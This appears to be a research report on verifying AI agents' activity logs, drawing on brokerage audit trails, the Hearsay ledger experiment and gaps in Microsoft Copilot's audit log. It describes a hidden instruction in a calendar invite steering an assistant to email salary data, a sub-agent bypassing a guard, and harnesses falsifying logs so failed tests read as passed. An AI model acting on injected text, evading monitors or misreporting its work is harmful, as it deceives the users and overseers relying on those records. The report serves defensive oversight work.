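*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and describes six places where an operator could put a checkpoint, ranging from a guard beside the model to a check inside the service that receives the request. It finds no standard that makes every action in every agent framework pass through an independent control.

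They give the example of a calendar assistant that a user has asked to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a hidden request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. If the assistant tries to comply, a guard beside the model can block the proposed email. But if the assistant has passed part of the job to a second agent that calls the email tool by another path, the email would bypass the guard and be missing from any log the guard kept. Only a check at the email service could guarantee a refusal.

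A checkpoint at the service receives a valid password and an outside recipient's address, but it may not receive the user's original request. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off, in which checkpoints near the model have more information about the task and those near the resource are harder to avoid. For logging, this is a reason to put a gateway near the exit and keep a second log near the model to explain the entries. Without the second log, a reviewer could have a complete list of network connections and still learn very little about what the agent was trying to do.

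Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for running agents on Amazon's computers, comes fairly close to a mandatory checkpoint. Surapani and colleagues conclude, from its documentation and without an audit of a working installation, that every call passes through Amazon's permission system. The system covers the call to a function, but not any website the function then contacts.

Operators may also leave gaps to save time. Surapani and colleagues estimate that a full judgement about an action's purpose and authority could take tens or hundreds of milliseconds, and they warn that skipping checks on low-stakes calls creates openings for attackers. Tallam's simulated reasoning plane took 5 to 15 microseconds on average, but it had just 32 policy clauses to apply and no real equipment to wait for. An operator who doesn't have time for a full judgement on every action can still number and record each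 one. A gateway that only numbers and records actions would also be easier to keep small enough to verify than one that has to interpret an agent's plans.

A correct list of routes can go out of date during a run. Surapani and colleagues point out that some agents install plugins, connect to new tool servers or start other agents that nobody listed. They suggest tying an agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its configuration, so that any such change cancels the credentials until somebody approves it. Blocking every connection except the one to the gateway would also help. A new plugin would then have to use the gateway, and the reviewer could list the few permitted exits without imagining every possible one.

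The connection to the model is usually one of those permitted exits, and it can also hide actions from the operator. Some model providers run web searches on their own servers. The agent's request to the model would pass through the operator's gateway and get a number, but the searches would start from the provider's network, where only the provider could log them.

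## Trading records checked against a counterparty's records

When an agent's action runs on another company's computers, that company may have its own record of the action. US regulators use such records to check what stockbrokers report. Their scheme tests a log of events rather than a balance on a particular date, so it is closer to checking an agent's log than the search for unrecorded liabilities is.

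The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a central database of orders and trades in US shares and listed options. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, required it so that regulators could follow an order from one firm to the next. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, run the database under an agreement called the CAT NMS Plan. Broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, must report to it.

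### How two firms report one order

The CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Reporting Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2026) lists the events that broker-dealers report, including receiving an order, sending it to another firm, changing it, cancelling it, executing it and dividing the shares among customers' accounts.

Suppose a customer asks Broker A to buy 500 shares, and Broker A passes the order to Broker B:

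1. Broker A reports the new order.
2. Broker A sends the order to Broker B under an identifier, the routed order ID, and reports an "Order Route" event with that ID.
3. Broker B accepts the order and reports an "Order Accepted" event with the same ID.
4. The CAT's software looks for the two reports and links them.

Other identifiers link each broker's reports on its own handling of the order, so a regulator can follow the customer's request through both firms to the trade.

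This reconciliation works in both directions, so if either Broker A or Broker B leaves out its report, the other's has no match. Each firm writes only its own report, whereas in double-entry bookkeeping one company writes both entries.

Both firms have to report exactly the same order ID. In the CAT NMS Plan's *For orders received electronically from another CAT Reporter*, for example, Broker A sends an order with the ID AB_0001. If the receiving firm reports it as AB001, the software marks the route as unlinked.

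### What an unlinked event means

An unlinked event is a report that should link to another firm's report but doesn't. The other firm may have failed to report, reported late or copied the ID wrongly. If a firm uses the same ID details for two orders, all the reports involved fail to link. An unlinked event is therefore a reason to investigate, like a gap in the museum's ticket numbers.

The CAT's feedback to a firm covers the firm's own unlinked reports and other firms' unlinked reports that name it. The second kind is more useful for completeness, because a firm that failed to report an order has no report of its own to prompt a search. According to A-Team Insight's *The Next CAT Deadline Is Here and the Error Rate Is High*, firms have to resolve some failed matches by talking to each other.

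Rejected orders are an exception to two-sided reporting. If Broker B rejects the order, Broker A reports the route and marks it as rejected, but Broker B reports nothing. The software then has no second report to check against Broker A's.

### Error rates

The July issue of the CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update Newsletter* (2026) reported June error rates of 0.1789 per cent for equities and 0.2010 per cent for options. The August issue reported lower rates for July, 0.0904 per cent for equities and 0.0528 per cent for options.

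These figures are the number of errors divided by the number of records processed, not rates of omission. Most of the errors can be late reports. On 3 March 2026, for example, the CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update* (2026) counted 111 million errors among 107 billion equities records, and 99 million of those errors were late records. An order that neither firm reported would not be counted as an error or as a record.

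The daily figures for orders received from other firms are more informative, because they show what happens to failed matches over time. For equities orders received on 18 February, the error rate was 1.53 per cent on the next trading day and 0.03 per cent by the fifth. Late reports probably explain most of the fall, since 0.86 per cent of all that day's equities records arrived late. For options orders received on 20 February, the rate started at 1.14 per cent and was still 1.11 per cent on the fifth day. A reviewer looking for missing reports would do better to start with the options orders, because their error rate barely fell.

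### Fines for missing and inaccurate reports

FINRA can fine firms that don't report properly. The clearest case of missing reports comes from the Order Audit Trail System (OATS), which preceded the CAT. In 2015 FINRA fined Goldman Sachs Execution & Clearing $1.8 million after the firm failed for about seven years to report a substantial number of order events from its private trading venue, according to WatersTechnology's *Finra Fines Goldman Sachs Ex & Clearing $1.8 Million*. A legal duty to report evidently doesn't guarantee that omissions are corrected quickly.

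In August 2023, the broker Instinet agreed to pay $3.8 million to settle what Katten's *FINRA Settles First Significant CAT Reporting Enforcement Action* describes as the first significant CAT case. Instinet had missed the June 2020 deadline to start reporting and sent billions of events late (Brasseur, 2023, *Instinet fined $3.8M by FINRA over deficient CAT reports*), so the central record was incomplete until those reports arrived.

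Other cases concern accuracy. Reuters' *Goldman Sachs fined for failing to properly report billions of trades* (2025) describes a $1.45 million fine after coding errors led Goldman to report 36.6 billion trades inaccurately. Those reports existed, so counting them would not have revealed the errors.

### The review of the CAT

Two-sided reporting is expensive. In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to operate, but by 2025 the cost had passed $248 million, according to Mondaq's *The CAT’s Ninth Life*. The SEC has since been cutting the CAT back. Katten's *Declawing The CAT* (2025) describes an order that dropped the routine next-day linking of reports and kept only the final version, due on the fifth trading day.

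In March 2026 the SEC (2026) approved further cost-saving changes. The CAT's operators may delete data more than three years old, and exchanges may stop reporting messages they received and rejected. The second change removes another record a regulator could have used to check a broker's account of a rejected order.

In April the SEC asked for comments on the whole scheme, including whether to narrow two-sided reporting. If only the sender had to report an order, the CAT would have fewer records to process, but nobody could use the receiver's reports to find orders the sender had left out.

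On 20 November the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the CAT and pay for it with money from Congress. Firms would report substantially the same information as now, and National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* says the SEC expects the current linking procedures to continue. Firms would no longer face numerical limits on error rates, but would have to correct their errors under written policies that they review every year. The proposal is open for comment until 60 days after its publication in the Federal Register, so the existing rules still apply.

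### The European duty to reconcile

European Union law leaves more of the checking to the firm. Article 15 of Delegated Regulation 2017/590 requires investment firms to ensure that the transaction reports they send to regulators are complete and accurate. A firm must regularly compare its front-office records (those from the systems its traders use) with samples of data from the regulator. If the regulator provides no samples, the firm must compare its records with the reports it submitted or others submitted for it.

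To find trades it failed to report, the firm has to trace from the traders' records to the regulator's data. The sample of that data should include every report for a given period, such as one trading day. If the regulator picked 100 reports at random, the firm couldn't tell whether a missing trade had gone unreported or just hadn't been picked.

This is a weaker test than the CAT's because both sets of data come from the same firm. It can find a trade that got lost between the trading desk and the regulator, but not one that the desk never recorded, which the other broker's report could reveal under the CAT.

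### Matching an agent's calls

To test an agent's log in the same way, a reviewer needs a second record of the same actions, kept by a party or process that neither the agent nor its harness controls. The obvious candidate to keep it is the tool server, the program that receives the agent's request and carries it out. Matching the two records would also require most of what the CAT provides.

| Requirement | Between two brokers | Between an agent and a tool server |
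|---|---|---|
| A second party that must report | Both have a legal duty | Usually no such duty |
| A shared identifier | Routed order ID | Often in the messages, but not always in both logs |
| Synchronised clocks | Firms certify theirs each year | Common, but rarely certified |
| A fixed list of events | One specification for every firm | No common list |

The first row shows the biggest difference. A company that runs a tool server may log requests for billing or security, but it can usually decide what to keep and whether to show it to anyone. An operator could require the company by contract to keep and share the log. This wouldn't help if the operator ran the tool server itself, because it would then control both records.

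Identifiers are easier. In the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, each request has an ID and the server repeats it in the reply. Those IDs can be as simple as 1, 2 and 3, so two agents may use the same ones. The operator would do better to give every call a unique ID and ask the server's owner to log it unchanged.

The CAT's software links reports without relying on timestamps, although regulators need accurate times to put events in order. For agent logs, clocks become important when the two sides' records have no shared ID. Suppose an agent sends three identical searches within a second and the server's log has only two. If the clocks differ by two seconds, a reviewer can tell that one search is missing from the server's log but not which one.

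The list of events has to define what counts as one action. An agent's log may have one entry for "update customer records" where the server's log has forty database changes. Both logs are correct, but a reviewer who matched them line by line would report thirty-nine omissions. The operator and the server's owner also have to decide whether to log refused requests. If the server doesn't log them, the reviewer can't check whether the agent's log includes them all.

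### Events missing from both records

Matching cannot directly reveal an event that neither party recorded. If Brokers A and B used the same faulty reporting software, it could lose both reports of an order, and the CAT would have no unlinked event to investigate. Statisticians can sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many events are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

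Suppose an agent's log has 900 events, a tool server's log has 800, and 720 events are in both. The server recorded 720 of the agent's 900 events, or 80 per cent. If it also recorded 80 per cent of all the events that happened, its 800 entries imply a total of 1,000:

estimated total = 900 × 800 ÷ 720 = 1,000

The two logs together contain 980 different events (900 + 800, minus the 720 that appear in both). That leaves an estimated 20 events in neither log.

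| | In the server's log | Not in the server's log | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's log | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Not in the agent's log | 80 | 20 (estimated) | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The estimate depends on correct matching. If the server's software changed the format of 20 IDs, the reviewer would find only 700 matches and estimate a total of about 1,029 events, with the extra events resulting from the format change.

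The estimate also assumes that the logs miss events independently, so that an event missing from the agent's log is no more or less likely than any other to be missing from the server's. If one log tends to catch what the other misses, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high. With an agent and a tool server, the estimate is more likely to be too low, because a busy network or a crash can make both logs miss the same events.

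Suppose 1,000 events happened, 800 in normal conditions and 200 while the system was overloaded. Each log independently recorded 95 per cent of the normal events but only half of those during the overload. On average, each log would contain 860 events, with 772 in both, so the reviewer would estimate a total of about 958. That implies about 10 events are missing from both logs, when the true number is 52. If the reviewer knew which events came from the overloaded period, they could correct the error by estimating the two periods separately.

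No such correction is possible for a blind spot that both logs share. Suppose the agent changed 200 files in a shared folder that neither log covers, in addition to the 1,000 events in the first example. The reviewer would still count 900, 800 and 720, and estimate that 20 events were missing from both logs, when the true number would be 220.

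## The Hearsay experiment: a second record of agent runs

No law makes a tool server report what an agent asked it to do, so an operator who wants a second record of a run will usually have to create one. In the Hearsay experiment, Dai and colleagues did this for 364 runs of coding agents and compared their record with the harness's log in both directions. It is the closest experiment so far to a two-way audit of agent logs. They call whoever keeps such an outside record a second writer. The name Hearsay comes from the courtroom rule that a party's statements about its own conduct don't prove what it did. The preprint dates from September 2026, and a revised version adds tests from November.

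### The runs and the ledger

Aider, Cline and opencode are products for programmers, while SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent are research tools. Dai and colleagues gave all five harnesses the same fourteen tasks, each a fault in a program that the agent had to fix. Eight tasks recreate failures from real production software with synthetic data. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source projects. Each harness attempted every task twice, for at most seven minutes each time.

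| Model driving the agent | Harnesses | Runs | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 5 | 140 | Developing the checks and testing readers |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 5 | 140 | Testing the checks on new logs |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 | 84 | Testing the checks with every rule fixed in advance |

The second record, called the ledger, covers two points that a harness can't avoid. On the model side, a proxy program forwards every message between the harness and the model and keeps a copy. On the environment side, the ledger lists every program that starts and every file that changes. A hash chain links the rows, and a public service timestamps the latest one. Another small program copies the harness's log as it grows, so any later edit would make the log differ from the copy.

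Apart from the rules for reading each log format, the ledger mechanism takes only about 230 lines of code, and the proxy typically delayed a call by about a millisecond. The ledger took up 2.78 times as much storage as the logs it checked, though Dai and colleagues calculate that a more compact version would need only 1.08 times as much.

### Two checks

The software first splits each log into units. A unit is one piece of text from the model, the arguments of one tool call or the output of one tool. Two checks then compare the units with the ledger:

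- The *query* starts from each unit in the ledger and looks for it in the harness's log. If the unit isn't there, the harness left it out. An auditor would call this tracing.
- The *reverse check* starts from each unit in the log and looks for it in the ledger. If it finds no match, the harness either invented the entry (a fabrication) or changed the text of a real one (a rewrite). This is vouching.

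If a tool reports that three tests failed but the harness logs that they passed, the reverse check flags the altered text because it has no match in the ledger. The equivalent in the wholesaler's books would be a real delivery entered at the wrong price.

The query traces messages, tool calls and tool results, but not the ledger's rows for programs started and files changed, because the harnesses' logs have no corresponding entries. So the experiment tests only whether a log is a complete record of the exchange between the harness and the model. An operator who needs a complete record of the agent's effects would have to widen what the log must cover and add a check for those effects.

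### The calls that SWE-agent dropped

The query found omissions in a harness that nobody had tampered with. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. In one run the model sent three calls in a single reply, so SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call. The model then sent one. The ledger has four messages from this exchange, but SWE-agent's log has only the last two, and nothing in the log shows a gap before them.

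Tool calls were often missing from SWE-agent's logs when GPT-5.5 drove the agent. The model made 412 calls in 28 runs, and the logs for 19 of those runs omit a total of 37 calls, or 9 per cent. The model had sent 21 of the missing calls alongside others, and 14 included an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept. Dai and colleagues could not explain the remaining two. The query flagged only 15 of the 19 incomplete logs because the other four didn't cross the thresholds set in advance.

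SWE-agent refused nearly all of these calls, so they presumably changed nothing. A log meant to list only the actions an agent carried out could omit them and still be complete. But an investigator would want to know if an agent had tried to delete a database and been refused, and nothing in SWE-agent's log would lead them to ask.

The number of misleading logs also depended on the model. With the same version of SWE-agent, the checks found misleading gaps or labels in 4 of 28 logs from runs with Claude Sonnet 5 and in 12 of 28 from runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An operator who has tested a harness's log with one model should therefore test it again before switching to another.

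The checks covered 365 unaltered logs from all five harnesses and found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 from SWE-agent and two from Aider. The true number is at least 37, because the query missed four of the SWE-agent logs with dropped calls.

### A valid seal on a false log

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to Aider to test whether it would expose a false log, then made Aider falsify its log during each run. In 14 runs, Aider left out the model's first reply. In another 14, Aider added a claim the model had never made, that every test now passed. All 28 logs passed the hash chain's verification, because the chain had sealed exactly what Aider wrote.

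The query found all 14 missing replies, and the reverse check found all 14 invented claims. Neither check flagged anything in the 28 ordinary Aider logs from the Claude Sonnet 5 runs.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a sealed log that reveals later edits and deletions, but lists completeness as "an explicit non-goal".

Few existing harnesses offer even a reliable seal. Dai and colleagues found that none of the sixteen frameworks kept a record an outsider could check. They also graded how well each one preserved its record of a session. Fourteen either kept no durable record or rewrote or deleted parts of it in normal use. The other two only added to their records. The survey left out harnesses without public source code, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, so some of those may do better.

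### Readers with only the log

Without a second record, an investigator has to judge the log by reading it. Dai and colleagues tested three AI models as readers: Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They also recruited human volunteers.

The logs helped the models identify faults in the runs. With a log and two outside documents (the output of the failing test and the final changes to the code), the models identified the fault in 74 to 91 per cent of runs. With only the final code, they identified it in at most 17 per cent. A panel of five people, deciding by majority, identified it in 11 of 14 runs.

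The readers were much worse at noticing changes to a log. For 115 of the runs driven by Claude Sonnet 5, a script copied the log and removed, changed or added one unit in the copy. Dai and colleagues kept improving the script until a model shown both versions could barely tell which one was altered. Each reader then saw one version at a time. Three people judged each copy, and their majority verdict was used as the human result.

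| Reader | Omissions noticed | Rewrites noticed | Fabrications noticed | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39% | 39% | 66% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 79% | 93% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22% | 46% | 80% | 20% |
| Humans | 35% | 25% | 46% | 10% |

DeepSeek flagged 22 per cent of the logs with an omission and 20 per cent of the unaltered ones, so it could hardly distinguish them. Gemini detected the most omissions, but it also flagged two in five unaltered logs. Every reader detected fabrications more often than omissions, probably because a missing entry leaves nothing to examine.

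The falsified Aider logs gave a similar result. When asked directly whether each log was a faithful account, Claude Sonnet 5 doubted 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 unfalsified logs. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 unfalsified ones. Claude Sonnet 5 doubted all 14 logs with the invented claim. But when asked only what had happened in those runs, it quoted the claim every time as the agent's own report.

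The models also overstated the support for their answers. They had to quote the passages behind each answer and mark whether each passage rested on anything besides the agent's own words. Claude Sonnet 5 marked 87 per cent of its quotations as having such support, but a mechanical check found it for only 69 per cent. The gap between the two figures was 46 percentage points for DeepSeek and 55 for Gemini. An investigator who uses a model to summarise an agent's log should therefore not rely on the model's own rating of how well supported the summary is.

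In the Claude Sonnet 5 runs, giving the models the ledger as well as the log changed how often they identified the fault by at most about two percentage points. Dai and colleagues did not ask the models to look for alterations when they had the ledger, so a careful reader with both records might do better than the table suggests.

### Testing the checks on new logs

The checks found 98 of the 115 alterations in the logs that the readers had seen. This was an easy test, because Dai and colleagues had developed the rules on logs from the same runs, and the software could compare each altered copy with its original, which a real auditor would not have.

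They therefore ran the checks one log at a time on the DeepSeek runs, which they had not used to write the rules for splitting logs into units. In the stricter GPT-5.5 tests that followed, they also fixed the list of permitted exceptions before any of the runs began.

| Runs | Omissions found | Rewrites found | Fabrications found | All alterations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 |
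| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 |
| GPT-5.5, Cline and opencode | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 52 of 56 |

The last row includes a correction that Dai and colleagues made after seeing the results. The scoring script they had chosen in advance could not properly read opencode's database and found only 3 of its 8 omissions. After they decoded the database, the query found all 8. Without the correction, the total for Cline and opencode would be 47 of 56.

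The omission results are very good, but they measure a narrow ability. The script created omissions by deleting kinds of messages that the ledger normally contains, so the query could start from the missing item. The detection rate of 43 out of 44 is for omissions like these, and does not estimate how many of an agent's actions would be missing from both the log and the ledger.

### False alarms

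The reverse check initially flagged too many honest logs to be of much use. It flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs from the DeepSeek runs when it applied only the exceptions that Dai and colleagues had named beforehand.

Most of these false alarms came from the last tool output in a run. The harness normally sends each tool's output back to the model, so the output appears in the ledger's copy of the traffic. But the run may end before the last output is sent, leaving it only in the log. The reverse check then finds no match in the ledger and reports a fabrication. Dai and colleagues had allowed for this with Cline, but it also occurred with SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent. SWE-agent accounted for 27 of the 37 flagged logs.

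After they extended that exception and added one for Aider, the reverse check flagged only one of the 115. They wrote those exceptions after reading the logs, so the lower figure is weak evidence of how the check would perform on new logs.

The difference matters because altered logs are probably rare. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 logs, of which 10 are altered. With the original exceptions, the reviewer would expect nine or ten real finds and about 320 false alarms. With the later exceptions, the reviewer would expect about nine false alarms.

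The GPT-5.5 runs were a fairer test. With the exceptions fixed in advance, the reverse check flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs from the three harnesses, and later none of the 56 from Cline and opencode. To confirm that the check could detect mismatches, Dai and colleagues compared 199 unaltered logs with ledgers from different tasks, and it flagged every one. If the logs count as independent, the result from the first 84 is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

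A reviewer would also have to investigate the query's findings. The query flagged missing content in 21 of the 140 unaltered GPT-5.5 logs. Fifteen were SWE-agent logs with dropped calls, and six were Cline logs with shortened copies of long files. The two records do differ in these cases, so the findings aren't false alarms, but someone has to explain the differences, as in any reconciliation.

The exceptions can hide alterations. In the three-harness test, the reverse check missed one rewrite, which changed "failed" to "passed" in the last tool output of a run. The exception for last outputs applied regardless of the text. The check detected a similar change in a Cline log but discarded the finding under an exception for shortened outputs. Accountants run the same risk when they agree that differences of a certain kind are harmless and stop examining them.

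### When the harness misinforms the model

In the NMC Health case, executives allegedly altered documents before the auditor relied on them. The ledger's model side has a similar weakness, because a tool's output reaches the model through the harness. If the harness changes the output on the way, the proxy and the log both record the false version, so the two records agree and both checks pass.

Dai and colleagues built this case with mini-swe-agent. They added code that replaced the output of a failing test with a passing one before it reached the model or the log. Eleven of the 14 runs had a failing result to replace. The environment side had recorded the test program's exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, which is normally zero only if it succeeded. Comparing those codes with the logged results flagged all 11 altered runs and none of 14 honest ones.

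The agent fixed the fault in 12 of the 14 runs despite the false results. In the other two, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported from the log alone that the fault remained, but when it also had the ledger, it said both times that the agent had fixed the fault. Two runs are too few to generalise from, but they illustrate how a second record can mislead when part of it came through the party being examined.

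The environment side alone wouldn't be enough either. It doesn't contain the messages, so the query couldn't trace a missing reply or a refused tool call. Exit codes are also coarse evidence. If the harness misreported the contents of a file the agent had asked to read, the program that read the file would still have finished with a normal exit code.

The environment side lists programs started and files changed, but not file reads, so the ledger contains what an agent read only if the text went to the model. The reverse check ignores prompts that the harness writes, because no outside record confirms them. If a harness added a false prompt to its log, the check would not report it.

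### Short tasks and one operator

All the tasks were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, while an agent that works for days across email, cloud services and other agents has more routes out of its environment. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the proxy was the only way out of the agent's network, and Dai and colleagues recorded no connection that bypassed it. They also gave the harness no way to write to the environment side of the ledger. These precautions meet some of the conditions for a gateway but would be harder to maintain on a busy company network.

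Confining a harness can also change how it behaves. When Dai and colleagues first repeated the falsified Aider runs in a closed network, Aider could not download a list of model settings, so it fell back to a much lower reply length limit. Seven runs ended after one call. The researchers then set the limit by hand, reran the whole test, and got the same results as before confining it.

The counts overstate the evidence because the same fourteen tasks recur throughout. However, Dai and colleagues registered their predictions before each experiment and published the ones that failed. Of 59 predictions about the later tests, 45 held as written. In a separate adversarial test, some fabrications passed the original checks, but none passed the repaired checks in a second round.

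One research team operated the sandbox, and the method depends on the operator being honest. The harness couldn't edit the ledger, but the owner of the database could, so an operator who wanted to hide an agent's actions could delete the same rows from both records.

### The model provider's copy

A model provider may keep its own copy of each call, which the agent's operator cannot change. Dai and colleagues retrieved these copies for all 708 model calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, within 24 hours of the calls. Every copy matched the ledger exactly, and both checks gave the same results with the provider's copies as with the ledger's.

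This is the strongest outside evidence in the experiment, but it covers only the model side, so it wouldn't reveal a harness that gave the model a false test result. An auditor would want the copies directly from the provider, as with bank statements.

The provider may not have a copy of every call. For the later runs, it returned copies of 192 of 268 calls with Cline and 234 of 316 with opencode. All of the copies matched, but about a quarter of the calls had no outside evidence to support them.

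Whether a copy exists depends largely on the customer's settings. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company stores responses made through its Responses API for at least 30 days by default. It also keeps monitoring logs, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. It uses these logs to help enforce its own policies, so an auditor shouldn't count on access to them.

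Approved OpenAI customers can choose Zero Data Retention, which overrides any request to store a response. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises these customers that it will not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, except for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. It says the organisations that want this protection handle health data, financial records and confidential plans. They have good reasons to want it, but it means the provider will have no copy to compare with the logs of some of the agents that have access to the most sensitive information.

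OpenAI has been testing a system that looks for misuse across many interactions without giving OpenAI staff access to the content. Under Zero Data Retention, the content stays on computers that the customer controls, so it wouldn't be independent evidence about that customer's agent. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the content on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with the customer's keys. That could help an auditor if the customer handed over the keys and couldn't delete or replace the stored messages.

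Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, requires business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An auditor would still need permission to see the data, and would have to ask within those 30 days. A reviewer who plans to wait a month for an agent's later effects to appear should therefore request the provider's copies first.

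## The file accesses missing from Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log

Few companies that buy an AI assistant could build a second record of its work, as Dai and colleagues did in a sandbox, so most rely on the supplier's log. In 2025, one such log, Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log, turned out to be missing some file accesses.

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, chats and documents, and Microsoft automatically keeps an audit log of its use. If an employee asks Copilot to summarize a document, the log should name that document so the company can later find out who used it.

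On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, was generating log entries to test a product when he noticed that the log was unreliable. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, he describes how Copilot could summarise a file without the log recording the access. This depended on how the user worded the request, so it could happen by chance or on purpose. The fault could hide employees' use of files they had permission to see, but it didn't let them open any others.

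Microsoft told Korman that it would release a full fix on 17 August and that he could publish the next day. Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity had presented the problem at a conference in August 2024, so it was at least a year old by then. According to Korman, Microsoft said on 14 August that it had no plans to tell customers.

Korman's post is also the source for Microsoft's position. He asked Microsoft for a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw. Microsoft replied that it issues these when customers have to take action, but Copilot would update automatically. It later said it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". Korman accepts that this rating fits Microsoft's policy on CVE numbers, but he disagrees with the policy.

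The automatic update is a poor reason not to tell customers about a fault in an audit log. It corrected later entries but not earlier ones, and a company investigating a leak from June 2025 would need to know that its log might be incomplete. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) mentions no specific harm from the fault, but this is only mildly reassuring because the fault removed the evidence a company would use to discover it.

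### An absent entry or an incomplete one

Accounts differ on what the log contained. Korman wrote that it was "empty". Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* say the fault left no entry, while heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes an entry that did not name the file. All four draw on Korman's post, so they are closer to interpretations of his account than to independent observations. Office 365 for IT Pros did test Copilot, but only after the fix, when the log named the files correctly.

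The log's design makes an incomplete entry seem more likely. Each entry has a fixed part, with an identifier, the user and the time, and a second part whose contents each application's developers control (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2024). The list of files is in the second part, in a field called AccessedResources. Microsoft's documentation defines this field as references to all the resources that Copilot accessed for a request, but Microsoft's description of the log format says only that an entry "can include" it. The field had been incomplete before. In *MC720180* (2024), Microsoft told administrators that it would soon start filling in the field for Copilot's use in meetings.

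An investigator who found an entry without a file name would at least know that an employee had used Copilot at 14:05 on a certain day, and could ask what for. If there were no entry, the investigator would not know to ask.

### Two measures of a log

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define separate measures for missing events and missing fields:

Action Coverage Rate = relevant actions with any information in the log ÷ all relevant actions

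Record Fidelity = the average share of required fields present, across the relevant actions that appear in the log

The relevant actions are those that matter under the company's policies, such as file reads, payments and approvals. The required fields are the minimum needed to reconstruct what each action did. A log can omit whole events, such as the tool calls that SWE-agent dropped, or it can list every event but omit a required field, such as the recipient of each email.

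Suppose an employee asks Copilot to summarise ten files, one at a time, and the fault affects three of the requests. The company requires four fields for each request: the user, the time, the application and the file.

| Log for the three affected requests | Action Coverage Rate | Record Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | 70% | 100% |
| Entry without the file's name | 100% | 92.5% |

In the second row, seven entries have all four fields and three have three of the four, so Record Fidelity is (7 × 1 + 3 × 0.75) ÷ 10.

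Record Fidelity gives every field the same weight, so the score is still high, at 92.5 per cent, even though the missing field is the one an investigator would need most. If the company required ten fields instead of four, the same fault would give a score of 97 per cent.

A single missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. Suppose only payroll staff may use Copilot on salary files. If the log doesn't name the file, an auditor can't tell whether a request from the sales department broke the rule. Nian and colleagues prove that when a field required by a rule is missing from every relevant entry, nobody can decide from the log whether the system complied, no matter how many entries of the same kind are added.

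The two measures depend on what the company counts as an action. If an action is a conversation with Copilot, an entry without a file name still records it. If an action is reading a file, the same entry may not record it, in which case the log is missing an event and not just a field.

The Action Coverage Rate also requires a count of the actions that happened, which the log can't provide. A reviewer can get a reliable count by, for example, performing the actions themselves.

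### Testing the log with known actions

Auditors have long used the test data method to check computerised accounts. They run invented transactions through the client's software and compare the results with the correct ones, which they work out in advance. At the wholesaler, an auditor could enter six fictional deliveries and check that six sales reach the ledger. Auditors often run the test on a copy of the software, so they also have to confirm that the company uses that version.

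An integrated test facility avoids this problem by using the live system. The auditor sets up a fictional customer or branch and processes its transactions alongside the real ones. The auditor must keep the fictional sales out of the published accounts, or the test will create a misstatement.

A reviewer could test an assistant's log of file reads in the same way:

1. Create test files with unique names and put a different made-up code in each.
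2. Ask the assistant for information from each file, and keep a separate list of the requests.
3. Check that each answer includes the right code, which confirms that the assistant used the file.
4. Wait for the log to catch up.
5. Trace every request on the list to an entry, and check that the entry names the file.

If the reviewer's last step were only to count entries, a log with an entry for every request but no file names would pass the test.

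Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a real test of this kind on Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog sells software that monitors such logs. In August 2025 its researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it, then searched the log 24 hours later. Four types of action that Microsoft documented as logged had left no entry, including removing the agent's login requirement and turning off its conversation logging. An attacker with permission to edit the agent could have opened it to strangers and extracted its data, with no record of the changes or the conversations.

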